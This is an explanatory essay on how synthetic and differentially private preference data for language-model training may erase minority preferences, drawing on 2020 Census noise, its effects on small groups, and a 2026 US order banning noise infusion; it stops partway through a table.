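# Minority values in synthetic and privacy-protected preference data

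## Preference data, and why it is replaced or protected

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers to a prompt someone prefers. Companies that build language models collect them because much of what people want from an answer (its tone, its caution, what it assumes about family or faith) is easier to recognise than to write down as a rule. Once a model can follow instructions, they train it further on these records to make it more likely to write the kind of answer people chose and less likely to write the kind they rejected.

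Developers increasingly alter preference records before training. Some replace part or all of each record with text and judgments from another model. Others add random noise so that nobody can infer a particular person's preferences from the finished model. Either change could leave preferences that few people hold less well represented, while leaving the average preference almost intact. An average improvement in the model therefore doesn't show whose values remain.

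### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who should decide about her dying father's treatment. The chatbot gives two answers, A, that the decision is his alone, and B, that the family should decide together with their imam. She picks B. The record contains her prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Some interfaces also let users mark how strongly they prefer an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes early work that used an eight-point scale, which the developers then reduced to a binary choice for training.

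To learn from many such records, developers need a rule that links choices to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every answer to a prompt x a single number, its reward r, and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

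Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference in reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The formula has no term for who is choosing. If one person in five always picks B, the best fit is a lead of about 1.4 for A, the same as if everybody picked B one time in five.

A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that returns this score. Its training minimises, on average over the records,

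$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. Her record pushes the score of B up relative to A, and pushes harder if the reward model had ranked them the other way round.

The reward model then steers the training of the language model itself. Developers look for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

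The first term is the average reward of the answers the model writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the model before preference training. D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty, so a large β keeps the trained model close to π_ref. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model within the range of text where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

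This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The trained model's odds of giving B rather than A are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by the exponential of their reward difference over β. So how likely the trained model is to give an answer like B depends on its score from the records and on how likely the reference model was to give such an answer.

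Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to remove the reward model altogether. Solving it for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is identical for both answers and cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that applies to the language model directly:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

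This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It trains on the pairs in one step and, in theory, aims at the same optimum.

### What a choice gives away, and what differential privacy promises

Her choice of B hints at her religion and how her family works. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that choices on political or ethical prompts can expose a person's beliefs or group membership, which could lead to harassment or discrimination at work. Training does not reliably hide this information. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) points to membership-inference attacks, which establish whether a given record was in the training data, and to models that later repeat sensitive examples they have memorised.

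Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) demonstrate this more directly in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*. They fine-tuned a language model on regional averages from the World Values Survey, an international survey that covers politics, religion and gender. An attacker with the model's parameters could then tell, with high probability, which region a set of answers came from. The attack recovered a region's profile but identified no individual respondent, so it is evidence about groups more than about individuals.

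Differential privacy is the standard formal protection. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that both large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed it. Take a randomised procedure M, such as a training run that ends in a model, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one protected unit. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set O of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

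The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. The number δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions to the guarantee, and some methods set it to zero.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor is e, about 2.7, so no outcome is more than 2.7 times as likely with her real choice in the data as with the opposite choice. Jiang and colleagues explain that an observer's odds about her preference can shift by at most the same factor. An observer who began 50% confident of her preference can end no more than 73% confident, and one who began at 10% can end no higher than about 23%.

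The simplest way to achieve differential privacy is randomized response, which flips each preference label with a known probability before anyone uses it. At ε = 1, that probability is 27%. Companies often use much weaker privacy settings. The blog *Ted is writing things* lists deployed Apple features with ε between 2 and 16, and at ε = 16 the factor e^ε is almost nine million.

An ε means little until one knows how D and D′ differ. Under label privacy they differ in one stated preference, while the prompt and both answers count as public. Jiang and colleagues defend this choice by citing a well-known summarization dataset in which the prompts are public Reddit posts, a model wrote the candidate summaries, and only the annotators' choices are private. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, object that real prompts can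 disclose a person's health or identity, and that protecting only the label leaves the prompts exposed. Jiang and colleagues concede the point for sensitive prompts. The disagreement is about where the prompts come from. Label privacy covers most of the risk when hired annotators compare answers to public questions, but a chatbot's own users need protection for the whole record (prompt, answers and label), because a question about a dying father already discloses something private.

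Protecting each record separately may not be enough, because one person usually contributes many. User-level privacy lets D and D′ differ in everything a single person supplied. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) defines it both for full records and for a person's labels alone, and shows how much noise it requires with randomized response. To protect a person who made m comparisons, each label must meet the guarantee at ε/m. With 100 comparisons and ε = 1, the paper's formula keeps each true label with probability 50.25%, barely better than a coin toss. Other methods lose less information, but the example shows why two systems advertised with ε = 1 may offer very different protection.

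The definition of differential privacy creates a tension with minority preferences because it limits the influence of any one person. The limit is looser for groups. When δ is zero, k people who change their data at once can alter the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^(kε). A preference that thousands share can therefore plainly shape the model, but the guarantee requires that a preference held by only one person stay nearly invisible.

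### What "synthetic" covers, and why developers want it

Preference data are synthetic when a model generated the prompt, the candidate answers or the judgment. People's role differs a good deal between these cases.

Generated answers are the oldest and most common form of synthetic preference data. In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, a model writes both candidate answers and a human picks one. Our questioner, for example, could choose B only because a model had written it. The answers in much of what developers call human data are therefore already synthetic.

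With generated judgments, a model chooses between answers instead of a person. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the model picks whichever of two answers better fits a written principle. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, describes this change as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that a model does.

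Some pipelines also generate the prompts, which affects which questions appear in the data at all. In *TaP* (2025), people design a taxonomy of topics, and models write the prompts, answer them and rank the answers. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) built a similar pipeline in *Human or Synthetic?*. Their generator wrote opening questions in the voice of randomly drawn personas and produced two answers to the last turn of each conversation. A second model then judged every pair 32 times, and the majority vote became the label.

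A dataset can also use both replacement and protection. Gao and Yang combine public prompts and model-written answers with judgments from scoring models trained on human records under differential privacy.

The main reason to generate preference data is cost. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to more than $10, and a model's judgment less than one cent. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 for a human comparison and one to two cents for a synthetic one, including generation. At their rates for general helpfulness data, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Human data also take longer to collect. In the typical smaller contract Lambert describes, the buyer pays around $500,000 for weekly deliveries over six weeks and expects to discard much of the early batches. Buyers must book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead.

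Cheap synthetic data do well on average quality. Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models on each source and had another model compare the results with reference answers. Synthetic data gave most of their benefit within a few hundred dollars of spending, and then the gains levelled off. Human helpfulness data overtook them for two of the three models, but only at $13,000, and human data never caught up on summarization. This kind of win rate measures how often a judge chooses an answer, not whether answers like B have disappeared.

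Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are high-noise and low-bias, while synthetic preference data are low-noise and high-bias. In the Banerjee study, the judge's 32 votes on helpfulness matched their own majority 92% of the time. Two human annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time on a separate set of only 50 comparisons. These figures are not strictly comparable, but they fit the rule. More data will average out random noise but will not remove a bias that every label shares. Lambert reports that many companies still regard human data as a major technical advantage.

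### Minority values and erasure

Minority values are preferences that a small share of the relevant population holds, whether or not the people who hold them form a demographic group. For example, people who want families to make medical decisions may cluster in certain communities, but people who want a chatbot never to joke about death probably share no demographic category. A preference can also be rare among a company's annotators and common among its users, so whether it counts as a minority value depends on which population is relevant.

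Erasure is a measurable loss of a group's preferences between the original human data and the processed data or trained model. If nobody with a particular preference took part in the collection, the data have a gap in coverage, which is also a serious fault but is not erasure, because the preference was never in the original data. The term covers desirable losses as well as harmful ones. For example, some annotators prefer insulting answers, and a developer may be glad to lose that preference.

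Counting labels is a poor way to measure whether a minority's preferences have been preserved. Suppose 5% of the original labels favour B, and a developer applies randomized response at ε = 1, which flips about 27% of all labels. About 29% of the noisy labels then favour B, because flipped majority labels outnumber the genuine ones. The minority looks about six times larger, although the data carry less information about it. An analyst who knows the flip rate can correct the total, but the estimate is less certain. To preserve the group's preferences, the data must still show what the group prefers, and the trained model must give answers that reflect it.

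### Why the census is a useful comparison, and where it stops

Statisticians faced a version of this problem before language model developers did. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes the census as the only reliable source of data for many small local governments. Users also depend on it for figures on small racial and ethnic groups. For 2020, the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy as its main way to protect published tables. The method adds controlled random noise to every table cell and divides a privacy budget among the tables.

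Preference data closely resembles census data in some respects. Both contain confidential answers from individuals, including small groups whose answers matter to them, and in both cases a single confidential source may serve many later uses. One census file is used to produce tables for redistricting, planning and research. A protected preference dataset of the kind Gao and Yang generate can be used to train any number of models with no further loss of privacy, because anything computed from protected data stays protected. Information lost at the source is then missing from every later use.

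The same amount of noise distorts a small count proportionally more than a large one, whatever is being counted. An error of 5 is 10% of a count of 50 but 0.1% of a count of 5,000.

The sizes of census errors do not carry over to preference training. A census publishes tables of counts in which a village has its own cell. Noise may make that count wrong, but Bureau staff can compare it with the confidential original. Training produces a single model, with no separate cell for the people who would choose B. Their records adjust the same parameters as everyone else's, and the result also depends on β and the reference model, which have no counterpart in a table. The census is also meant to count everyone and records each person's age, race and household, whereas preference data come from whichever annotators a vendor hired or whichever users clicked. Lambert lists as open questions who these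 people are and how many are needed to represent a population.

A census table can therefore help identify which groups to check in a trained model, but it cannot show how much those groups lose. No published study appears to measure, group by group, how private preference training affects minority preferences.

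## What census noise did to small places and groups

US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that could identify a respondent, so the Bureau alters its figures before release. For 2020, it switched from swapping records between places to adding random noise to its tables. It also ran the new method on the 2010 census and published the results as demonstration files, which let outsiders compare the noisy counts with the official ones for each group and place. The evidence here concerns counts and the decisions people base on them, not trained models.

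### From swapping to noise

In 1990, 2000 and 2010, the Bureau used swapping, which exchanged the record of a household in a small census block, the smallest unit in its tables, with that of a similar household in another block. The Bureau was more likely to select households with unusual characteristics or in very small blocks, according to Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*. Swapped households were the same size, so each block kept its exact total population, but its racial make-up could change. The Bureau kept the swapping rate secret, and Kenny and colleagues know of no published error figures for any of the three censuses.

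The Bureau lost confidence in swapping after it simulated an attack on its own 2010 tables. Its staff reconstructed individual records from the published figures, then matched them by age, sex and block to commercial data that included names. They estimated that this could reveal the race or ethnicity of 17% of the population with high certainty. The National Academies caution that a real attacker could not have checked the matches against confidential answers, that nobody outside the Bureau is known to have re-identified anyone from swapped tables, and that the Bureau had not published its full method by 2023.

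### How the TopDown algorithm works

The replacement, the TopDown algorithm, has four steps.

1. It tabulates the confidential records at six nested levels: nation, state, county, tract, block group and block. For the redistricting tables, every area has 2,016 cells, one for each combination of voting age, Hispanic origin, 63 race categories and eight housing types.
2. It adds a random number to each of many counts built from those cells, such as an area's total population. The random numbers average zero. Their typical size depends on how much of the privacy budget the Bureau has assigned to that count. The results are the noisy measurements.
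3. It then post-processes them. Working down from the nation to the blocks, it looks for whole, non-negative counts that stay close to the noisy ones and add up correctly from one level to the next. State populations must match the confidential totals exactly, and so must the number of housing units in each block.
4. It converts the adjusted counts into artificial individual records, from which the Bureau's ordinary software produces tables.

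Step 2 provides the differential privacy. Step 3 makes the numbers usable, since a town can't plan for minus four children.

The Bureau adjusted the method repeatedly as data users reported errors in the demonstration files. It replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces fewer extreme values. It also raised ε for the tables about people from 4 in October 2019 to about 17 in the redistricting file of August 2021. This increased the formal limit, e^ε, from about 55 to tens of millions. The National Academies say it is hard to know how much protection people actually get at such high settings.

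Towns, school districts and many Native American reservations do not fit the hierarchy because they cut across tracts or counties. About 40% of incorporated places cross a tract boundary. The Bureau has to assemble the counts for such places from fragments, each with its own error. According to the National Academies, the Bureau did not fully recognise this problem until December 2019, when data users presented their own comparisons at a workshop.

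### Why post-processing inflates small counts

The noise in step 2 is as likely to raise a count as to lower it. The bias comes from removing negative numbers. Suppose the true count is x and the algorithm adds Laplace noise of scale b, where b is the average size of the error. For a simple count, b = 1/ε. If the noisy result is negative, the algorithm replaces it with zero, which raises the average.

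The size of the push follows from two facts about the Laplace distribution. The probability that the noisy count falls below zero is ½e^(−x/b). When it does, it lies on average b below zero. Replacing negative results with zero therefore adds b × ½e^(−x/b) to the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; x + \text{noise})\big] \;=\; x + \frac{b}{2}\, e^{-x/b}$$

Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck prove this result by integration in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021). With b = 5 (ε = 0.2), the result gives the following averages.

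| True count | Chance that the noisy count is negative | Average after replacing negatives with zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 34% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7% | 10.3 |
| 50 | 0.002% | 50.0 |

On average, a count of 2 nearly doubles, while a count of 50 stays the same. Gaussian noise changes the exact formula for the increase, but small counts still rise on average.

Because the counts must still add up to a total, people added to some blocks must be subtracted from others. Suppose there are 100 blocks and an ethnic group of 100 people who all live in one of them. Noise with b = 5 and the removal of negatives would add about 2.5 imaginary members to each of the 99 empty blocks, almost 250 in all. If the total must stay at 100, the non-negative least-squares solution subtracts the same amount, here about 14, from every block, stopping at zero. The group's real block ends up with about 86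 people, and the other 14 appear in blocks where no member lives.

This example is simplified to one level and one fixed total, but it matches the general pattern the National Academies describe, with upward bias for small populations and some downward bias for larger ones. "Small" here refers to the number in a cell, so a minority scattered over many cells tends to gain, while an equally small minority concentrated in one place can lose. The bias starts with the ban on negative counts. Fioretto and colleagues show that the other adjustments are harmless by themselves, since random rounding to whole numbers adds no bias and forcing results to a fixed sum does not widen the differences in bias between places.

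The same arithmetic applies to counts of preferences. In the earlier example, 5% of labels favoured B before randomized response at ε = 1. With 100 labels, an analyst who corrects for the flips will get an estimate of 5% on average, but more than a quarter of the time the estimate will be below zero. If the analyst reports those negative estimates as zero, the average rises to about 7%. This bias can arise in summaries of preference data and in methods that build new data from noisy counts, but not in training a model directly on the noisy labels, which doesn't involve replacing negative estimates with zero.

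### How large the errors were

Outsiders can't see the confidential counts, so Kenny and colleagues measured the error against substitutes. For total population, they used the published 2010 block totals, which match the confidential counts because swapping left them unchanged. For racial groups, they used the noisy measurements for 2010, which the Bureau released in 2023 after a lawsuit. A single noisy measurement is unreliable, but its error averages zero. The researchers subtracted the noisy count from the post-processed count in thousands of places and averaged the differences. The true counts cancel, which leaves an estimate of the average bias. A second, independent run of the algorithm on the same census let them estimate how much the results vary by chance.

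Post-processing reduced the average error in a block's population from 39.1 people to 4.9. The median populated block has 23 residents, so the raw measurements are useless at that scale and the final ones are rough. For comparison, Bureau researchers estimated ordinary coverage error (people the census missed or counted by mistake) at 5.5 people per block.

Post-processing therefore introduces bias, but it also removes most of the error, because totals for larger areas are fairly accurate and constrain the counts for the blocks inside them, and because a negative count is certainly wrong. Even in the simple Laplace case, replacing negative counts with zero halves the average error for an empty cell, from 5 to 2.5. Publishing only the raw measurements would avoid the bias but make the errors far larger for everyone.

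Coverage error grows with the size of a block, from 0.4 people in blocks with fewer than ten residents to 14.5 in blocks with more than 1,000. Kenny and colleagues found that the privacy error in racial counts stays roughly constant, at about three people per block. In a large block, that is small compared with the other errors. In the smallest blocks, it is several times the coverage error, and it can exceed the number of residents who belong to a small racial group. Kenny and colleagues also found that swapping, the method used in earlier censuses, was about equally inaccurate for racial counts, so users of those censuses faced similar errors without knowing it. Their estimates for individual racial groups are uncertain, though, because they depend on such noisy measurements.

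A group of any size can also lose accuracy because of how designers define categories and divide the privacy budget. In the census, the raw measurements were especially noisy for Hispanic people, who are not a small group nationally, because the Bureau measured Hispanic origin separately from race and gave that question a smaller part of the budget. Multiracial people had noisier measurements because their total is a sum of many separate counts, each with its own noise.

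Places undercounted in one run tended to be undercounted in the other. For total population, the correlation between a place's errors in the two runs was 0.45 for blocks, 0.60 for voting districts and 0.57 for towns and cities. It was about zero for tracts, which have their own position in the hierarchy. The highest correlation, 0.63, was for the voting-age population of towns and cities. Kenny and colleagues square this figure and conclude that roughly 40% of the variance is systematic. If each error consists of a fixed part and an independent random part, the correlation itself is the systematic share, which would make it 63%. Either way, part of the error comes from post-processing and from a place's position in the hierarchy, and averaging several runs would not remove that part.

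### What the errors did to decisions

Errors in counts matter most when people use the counts to make decisions. *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data* (Pujol, McKenna and colleagues, 2020) simulated several decisions based on noisy counts. It used standard privacy methods instead of the Census Bureau's algorithm, often at much stricter settings, so its figures show how noise interacts with a decision rule but don't measure the effects of the 2020 census noise.

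Their first case is Title I, a federal programme that gives about $6.5 billion a year in basic grants to school districts. A district's share depends on how many poor children it has, weighted by its state's spending per pupil. The researchers added Laplace noise to the number of eligible children in each of 888 Michigan districts, replaced negative results with zero, and calculated the average grants.

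| ε | Smallest districts receive | Largest districts lose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 times their proper share | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | 500 times | 50% |

Removing negative counts inflates the counts of small districts, so they gain. It also inflates the total, which reduces large districts' shares. In Florida, which has fewer and larger districts, the effect was almost absent at ε = 10 and slight at ε = 0.1.

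Better post-processing could reduce this bias but could not restore the missing detail. Pujol and colleagues point out that no differentially private method can reliably distinguish counts closer together than about (1/ε) log(1/δ), where δ here is the accepted chance of error. At ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, that is about 30 children, so no such method can reliably distinguish a district with eight poor children from one with none.

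The second case concerns the Voting Rights Act, which requires a county or town to provide election materials in a minority language if more than 5% of its voting-age citizens, or more than 10,000 of them, speak that language and have limited English. The group's illiteracy rate must also exceed the national average. Pujol and colleagues studied 175 jurisdictions that qualified for Spanish materials. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, Maricopa County in Arizona, with over four million residents, kept its status in every run, while Knox County in Texas, with fewer than 4,000, kept it in only 63% of runs. Both received noise of the same size, but Knox was much closer to the threshold.

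DAWA, a more elaborate privacy algorithm that adapts its noise to the data, made this worse. It groups similar places together and divides their noisy total evenly among them. Its average error was about the same as the Laplace method's at ε = 0.1 and 30% lower at ε = 0.01. But at both settings, some qualifying jurisdictions lost their status in every run because DAWA had merged them with places that did not qualify, and the average error did not reveal these losses.

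Pujol and colleagues also changed the rule to allow for noise. They estimated the probability that each jurisdiction truly qualified and granted the benefit when that probability exceeded a chosen threshold. At ε = 1, this could raise the worst-off jurisdiction's chance of correct treatment from about 54% to 80%, but it would also increase the number of jurisdictions printing materials unnecessarily from 334 to 870.

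Fioretto and colleagues explain mathematically why rules of this kind treat places unequally. Let P_i(x) be the outcome for place i when the true counts are x. For a smooth rule and independent noise with mean zero, the average error in the outcome is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}) \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 P_i}{\partial x_j^2}$$

The second derivatives measure how sharply the rule curves. A linear rule doesn't curve, so positive and negative errors cancel. A ratio curves most where its numbers are small. In the paper's example, 4 of 80 people in Loving County, Texas, and 160 of 3,305 in Union County, New Mexico, meet the language condition. Both shares are about 5%, but noise biases Loving County's far more. A threshold adds a sudden jump, and combining several conditions with "and" or "or" can widen the differences further.

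Census noise affects death rates because public health researchers calculate them by dividing deaths by population. In *Impacts of Census Differential Privacy for Small-Area Disease Mapping*, Li, Coull and colleagues (2022) estimated premature death rates for Black and white residents of Massachusetts census tracts. They used the original 2010 counts and three successive demonstration files, and tested the method on 100 simulated datasets. The overall inequalities by race and poverty remained in all versions. In the early files, the errors in individual tracts' rates were larger for Black residents than for white residents, but this gap was much smaller in the 2022 file.

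Weaker privacy protection may explain most of the improvement. The 2019 and 2020 files had the same ε and differed only in post-processing. Between them, the spread of errors in the expected number of Black deaths per tract fell by about a quarter, from 0.139 to 0.105. For the 2022 file, the Bureau weakened privacy by raising ε for the tables about people from 4 to almost 21, and the spread fell to 0.022. The Bureau made other changes too, so the higher ε may not account for the whole drop.

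Massachusetts is also an easier case than rural America. The National Academies report that the demographer Mueller analyzed the March 2022 file and found that, in a large percentage of highly rural counties, its number of Black, Hispanic or Native American residents differed from the original by 10% or more.

*The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares the original 2010 counts with a noisy demonstration file from April 2021 in several states. In the noisy file, racially mixed precincts lost people on average, while racially uniform precincts gained people. The researchers partly blame the Bureau's accuracy target, which gave priority to the largest racial group in each area. That group is smaller in a mixed area, so the target covers a smaller share of the population. The researchers also generated thousands of possible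 electoral maps and found that districts with equal populations in the noisy data could differ substantially in the original data, especially when the districts were small. In some cases, the number of districts with a non-white majority changed.

The Bureau then raised ε again and revised the post-processing. In their 2023 evaluation, Kenny and colleagues still found an undercount in areas that were 30% to 70% non-white, but it was only about one to three people per area. The earlier result is still useful as a warning about accuracy targets, but it doesn't describe the published 2020 data well.

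### Who was harmed

*Equitable differential privacy* (Kaul and Mukherjee, 2024) summarises a worry people have had about the new method from the start, that noise may erase or misrepresent small marginalised communities and that policies based on the wrong numbers may then deepen their disadvantage. The simulated voting decisions and the rural counts support this worry. But Kenny and colleagues' comparison with swapping, the earlier method, supports the view that the final method was on average no worse than swapping or ordinary census error.

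The two views are largely compatible. The reassuring results are mostly averages over thousands of places and come from the final settings, with a large ε. The alarming ones come from small places, early files or simulations with a much smaller ε. The remaining dispute is over how much a small residual error matters. The National Academies give the example of Tennessee, which distributes part of its sales tax by population, at about $115 a person. Among its roughly 70 towns with fewer than 500 people, about four could lose 25 or more residents to noise and another four could gain as many. The sums are only about $2,000 to $3,000, but these towns also have small budgets.

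The bias from replacing negative counts with zero can help small groups. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (Ko, Ziani and colleagues, 2024) examines surveys that allocate interviews in proportion to each group's population, which leaves small groups with few interviews and unreliable income estimates. When the researchers added noise to tract-level counts and replaced negatives with zero, small groups appeared larger and received more interviews. The count of Native Americans in Connecticut rose from 7,571 to 10,681 at ε = 0.1 and to 42,068 at ε = 0.01, and estimates for the group became more accurate.

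This benefit depends on a population figure more than five times too high, at a privacy level far stricter than the Bureau's. At ε = 1, the figure rose by less than 2%. Ko and colleagues also found that a survey designer can get a similar result by giving every group an equal number of interviews. An inflated count helps a group only when someone uses it to allocate something useful. If someone used the same count to calculate a disease rate, the disease would look rarer than it is.

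Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, cite an earlier work and write that differential privacy in the 2020 census reduced the reported population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by an average of 34%. This figure is very unlikely to describe the published 2020 counts, because outsiders have no exact 2020 counts to compare them with and could make such comparisons only with the demonstration files for 2010.

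Datta and colleagues do not name the file they used, but it was most plausibly an early one. The October 2019 file used an ε of 4 for people, and the Bureau did not give tribal areas their own branch of the hierarchy until September 2020. With later settings, about 5% of incorporated places with 500 or fewer residents had errors of 5% or more, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of a third. That result is for towns, however, and does not settle how accurate the final counts were for reservations. A loss is plausible even though small counts tend to rise, because a reservation may be a small place and still contain one of the largest concentrations of Native Americans in its area. It can then lose people to cells that should be empty, as the single inhabited block did in the example above.

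Exempting small groups from noise would expose them, because the only member of a group in a block is easier to pick out from a table than one of 200 similar neighbours. The Bureau swapped unusual households more often for this reason, and Li and colleagues describe the threat to privacy as greater for statistics on small populations. The 17% estimate from the simulated attack was published without a breakdown by group, so it does not show how much greater the threat is.

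Swapping addressed this risk by concentrating its changes on the households that stood out most. Differential privacy gives every person the same formal guarantee, and equal noise then distorts the smallest counts most in relative terms. Nagle and Kuhn, quoted by the National Academies, argue that people have never considered a place's population private, so the Bureau should have kept those totals exact and protected only residents' characteristics. That would keep a small town's population exact, as swapping did, but the counts of small groups within the town would still need noise.

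## When small groups are merged or withheld instead

An agency can publish less instead of adding noise. Coarsening merges small categories into broader ones, or replaces exact figures with rounded ones or ranges. Suppression leaves a figure out. Suppose a county has 40 Kenyan, 60 Ethiopian and 70 Nigerian residents. With noise, the published counts might be 46, 55 and 73, all slightly wrong. With coarsening, the table shows 170 Sub-Saharan Africans. That total is exact, but a clinic can't use it to decide whether to hire an Amharic interpreter.

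### The 2026 ban on noise in US statistics

On 4 June 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, issued Order DAO 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). The order bans "noise infusion", which it defines as modifying a dataset by adding random values to some entries, at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It makes coarsening the preferred method and suppression a last resort, for cases where the law forbids coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness. The legal duty to keep answers confidential stays in force.

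The U.S. Census Bureau counts swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion in its August explanation, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), although the order names neither. The ban therefore covers the swapping used in the 1990 to 2010 censuses as well as the differential privacy used in 2020. It doesn't affect tables already published. Outside researchers who work in secure federal data centres may still use noise in their own reports, and Bureau staff may use it in papers that carry a disclaimer.

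The department cites accuracy and public trust. Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics. NPR reported that it asked for examples and got no reply, in a story Michigan Public carried as *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Brookings notes in *What's the noise?* (2026) that supporters also find coarsening more transparent and easier to understand. They have a point, because readers can see that a table uses ten-year age bands but can't tell from a single published count how far noise has moved it.

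A coarsened figure can still reveal that someone belongs to a group. Suppose the Bureau rounds counts to the nearest ten, and a neighbour who knows of 14 group members on a block suspects that one more resident belongs. Fourteen rounds to 10 and fifteen rounds to 20, so a published 20 confirms the suspicion. Well-calibrated noise never gives that kind of certainty. Coarsening offers comparable protection only if the agency merges a great deal or withholds the figure. Johnson and Bowen argue in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* (2026) that the order moves practice closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau had called insufficient after simulating attacks on its data.

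Data users object mainly to the effect on small places. The Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and that even county data may become hard to publish. School planners who need children's ages by single year may get five- or ten-year bands. Detailed figures would be available only through secure research facilities, which many rural communities can't reach or staff. The association adds that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding, and that even critics of the 2020 noise are deeply concerned about the order. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) says noise let the Bureau publish more data for smaller places and populations.

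John Abowd, who led the Bureau's adoption of differential privacy as its chief scientist, told NPR that the 2030 redistricting data would need a complete redesign and that most mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families, in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), criticises the department for putting the order into effect immediately, without public comment, and for overriding its own agencies' technical expertise.

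Most of these objections are forecasts, and several come from people who built or relied on the old system. But the Census Bureau concedes the central one, accepting in its August statement that coarsening and suppression can reduce the amount and detail of published data, "especially for small geographic areas or population groups", because confidentiality risks are highest there. At a statisticians' conference on 2 August, Bureau leaders said they were not discontinuing any products, as Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*. Officials there also conceded that the rule would make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo in *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). Both statements can be true, because the Bureau could keep publishing a table but with fewer rows.

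Two days later, the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. On 4 September, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, urged the department to resolve the problem in a statement that the American Statistical Association also signed. The Bureau plans to finish moving the survey to the new methods by 2029 and to release a demonstration file for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Outsiders can't measure how much small groups lose until such files appear.

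### Detail in proportion to size

For one set of 2020 tables, the Bureau combined noise with coarsening. These tables count about 1,500 detailed groups, such as Kenyans, Lebanese or members of the Navajo Nation, and broader regional groups, such as Sub-Saharan Africans. *SafeTab-P* (Haney, Berghel and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm that produced them. For most combinations of a group and a place, the algorithm works in four steps.

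1. It spends 10% of the available privacy budget on a rough, noisy count of the group.
2. It compares that count with fixed thresholds to decide how finely to divide the group by age.
3. It spends the other 90% on noisy counts for the table it has chosen.
4. In areas smaller than a state, it withholds the group if it qualifies only for a total and that total is too small.

The first count needs noise because the choice of table reveals information about the group's size. Without noise, a table with nine age bands instead of four would prove that the group's true size was above the threshold.

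The Census Bureau lists the thresholds in *What You Should Know About the Upcoming Detailed Demographic and Housing Characteristics File A* (2023). "Local" here means counties, towns and census tracts. For detailed groups, it also includes Native American, Alaska Native and Native Hawaiian areas.

| What the group receives | Detailed group, nation or state | Detailed group, local | Regional group, nation or state | Regional group, local |
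|---|---|---|---|---|
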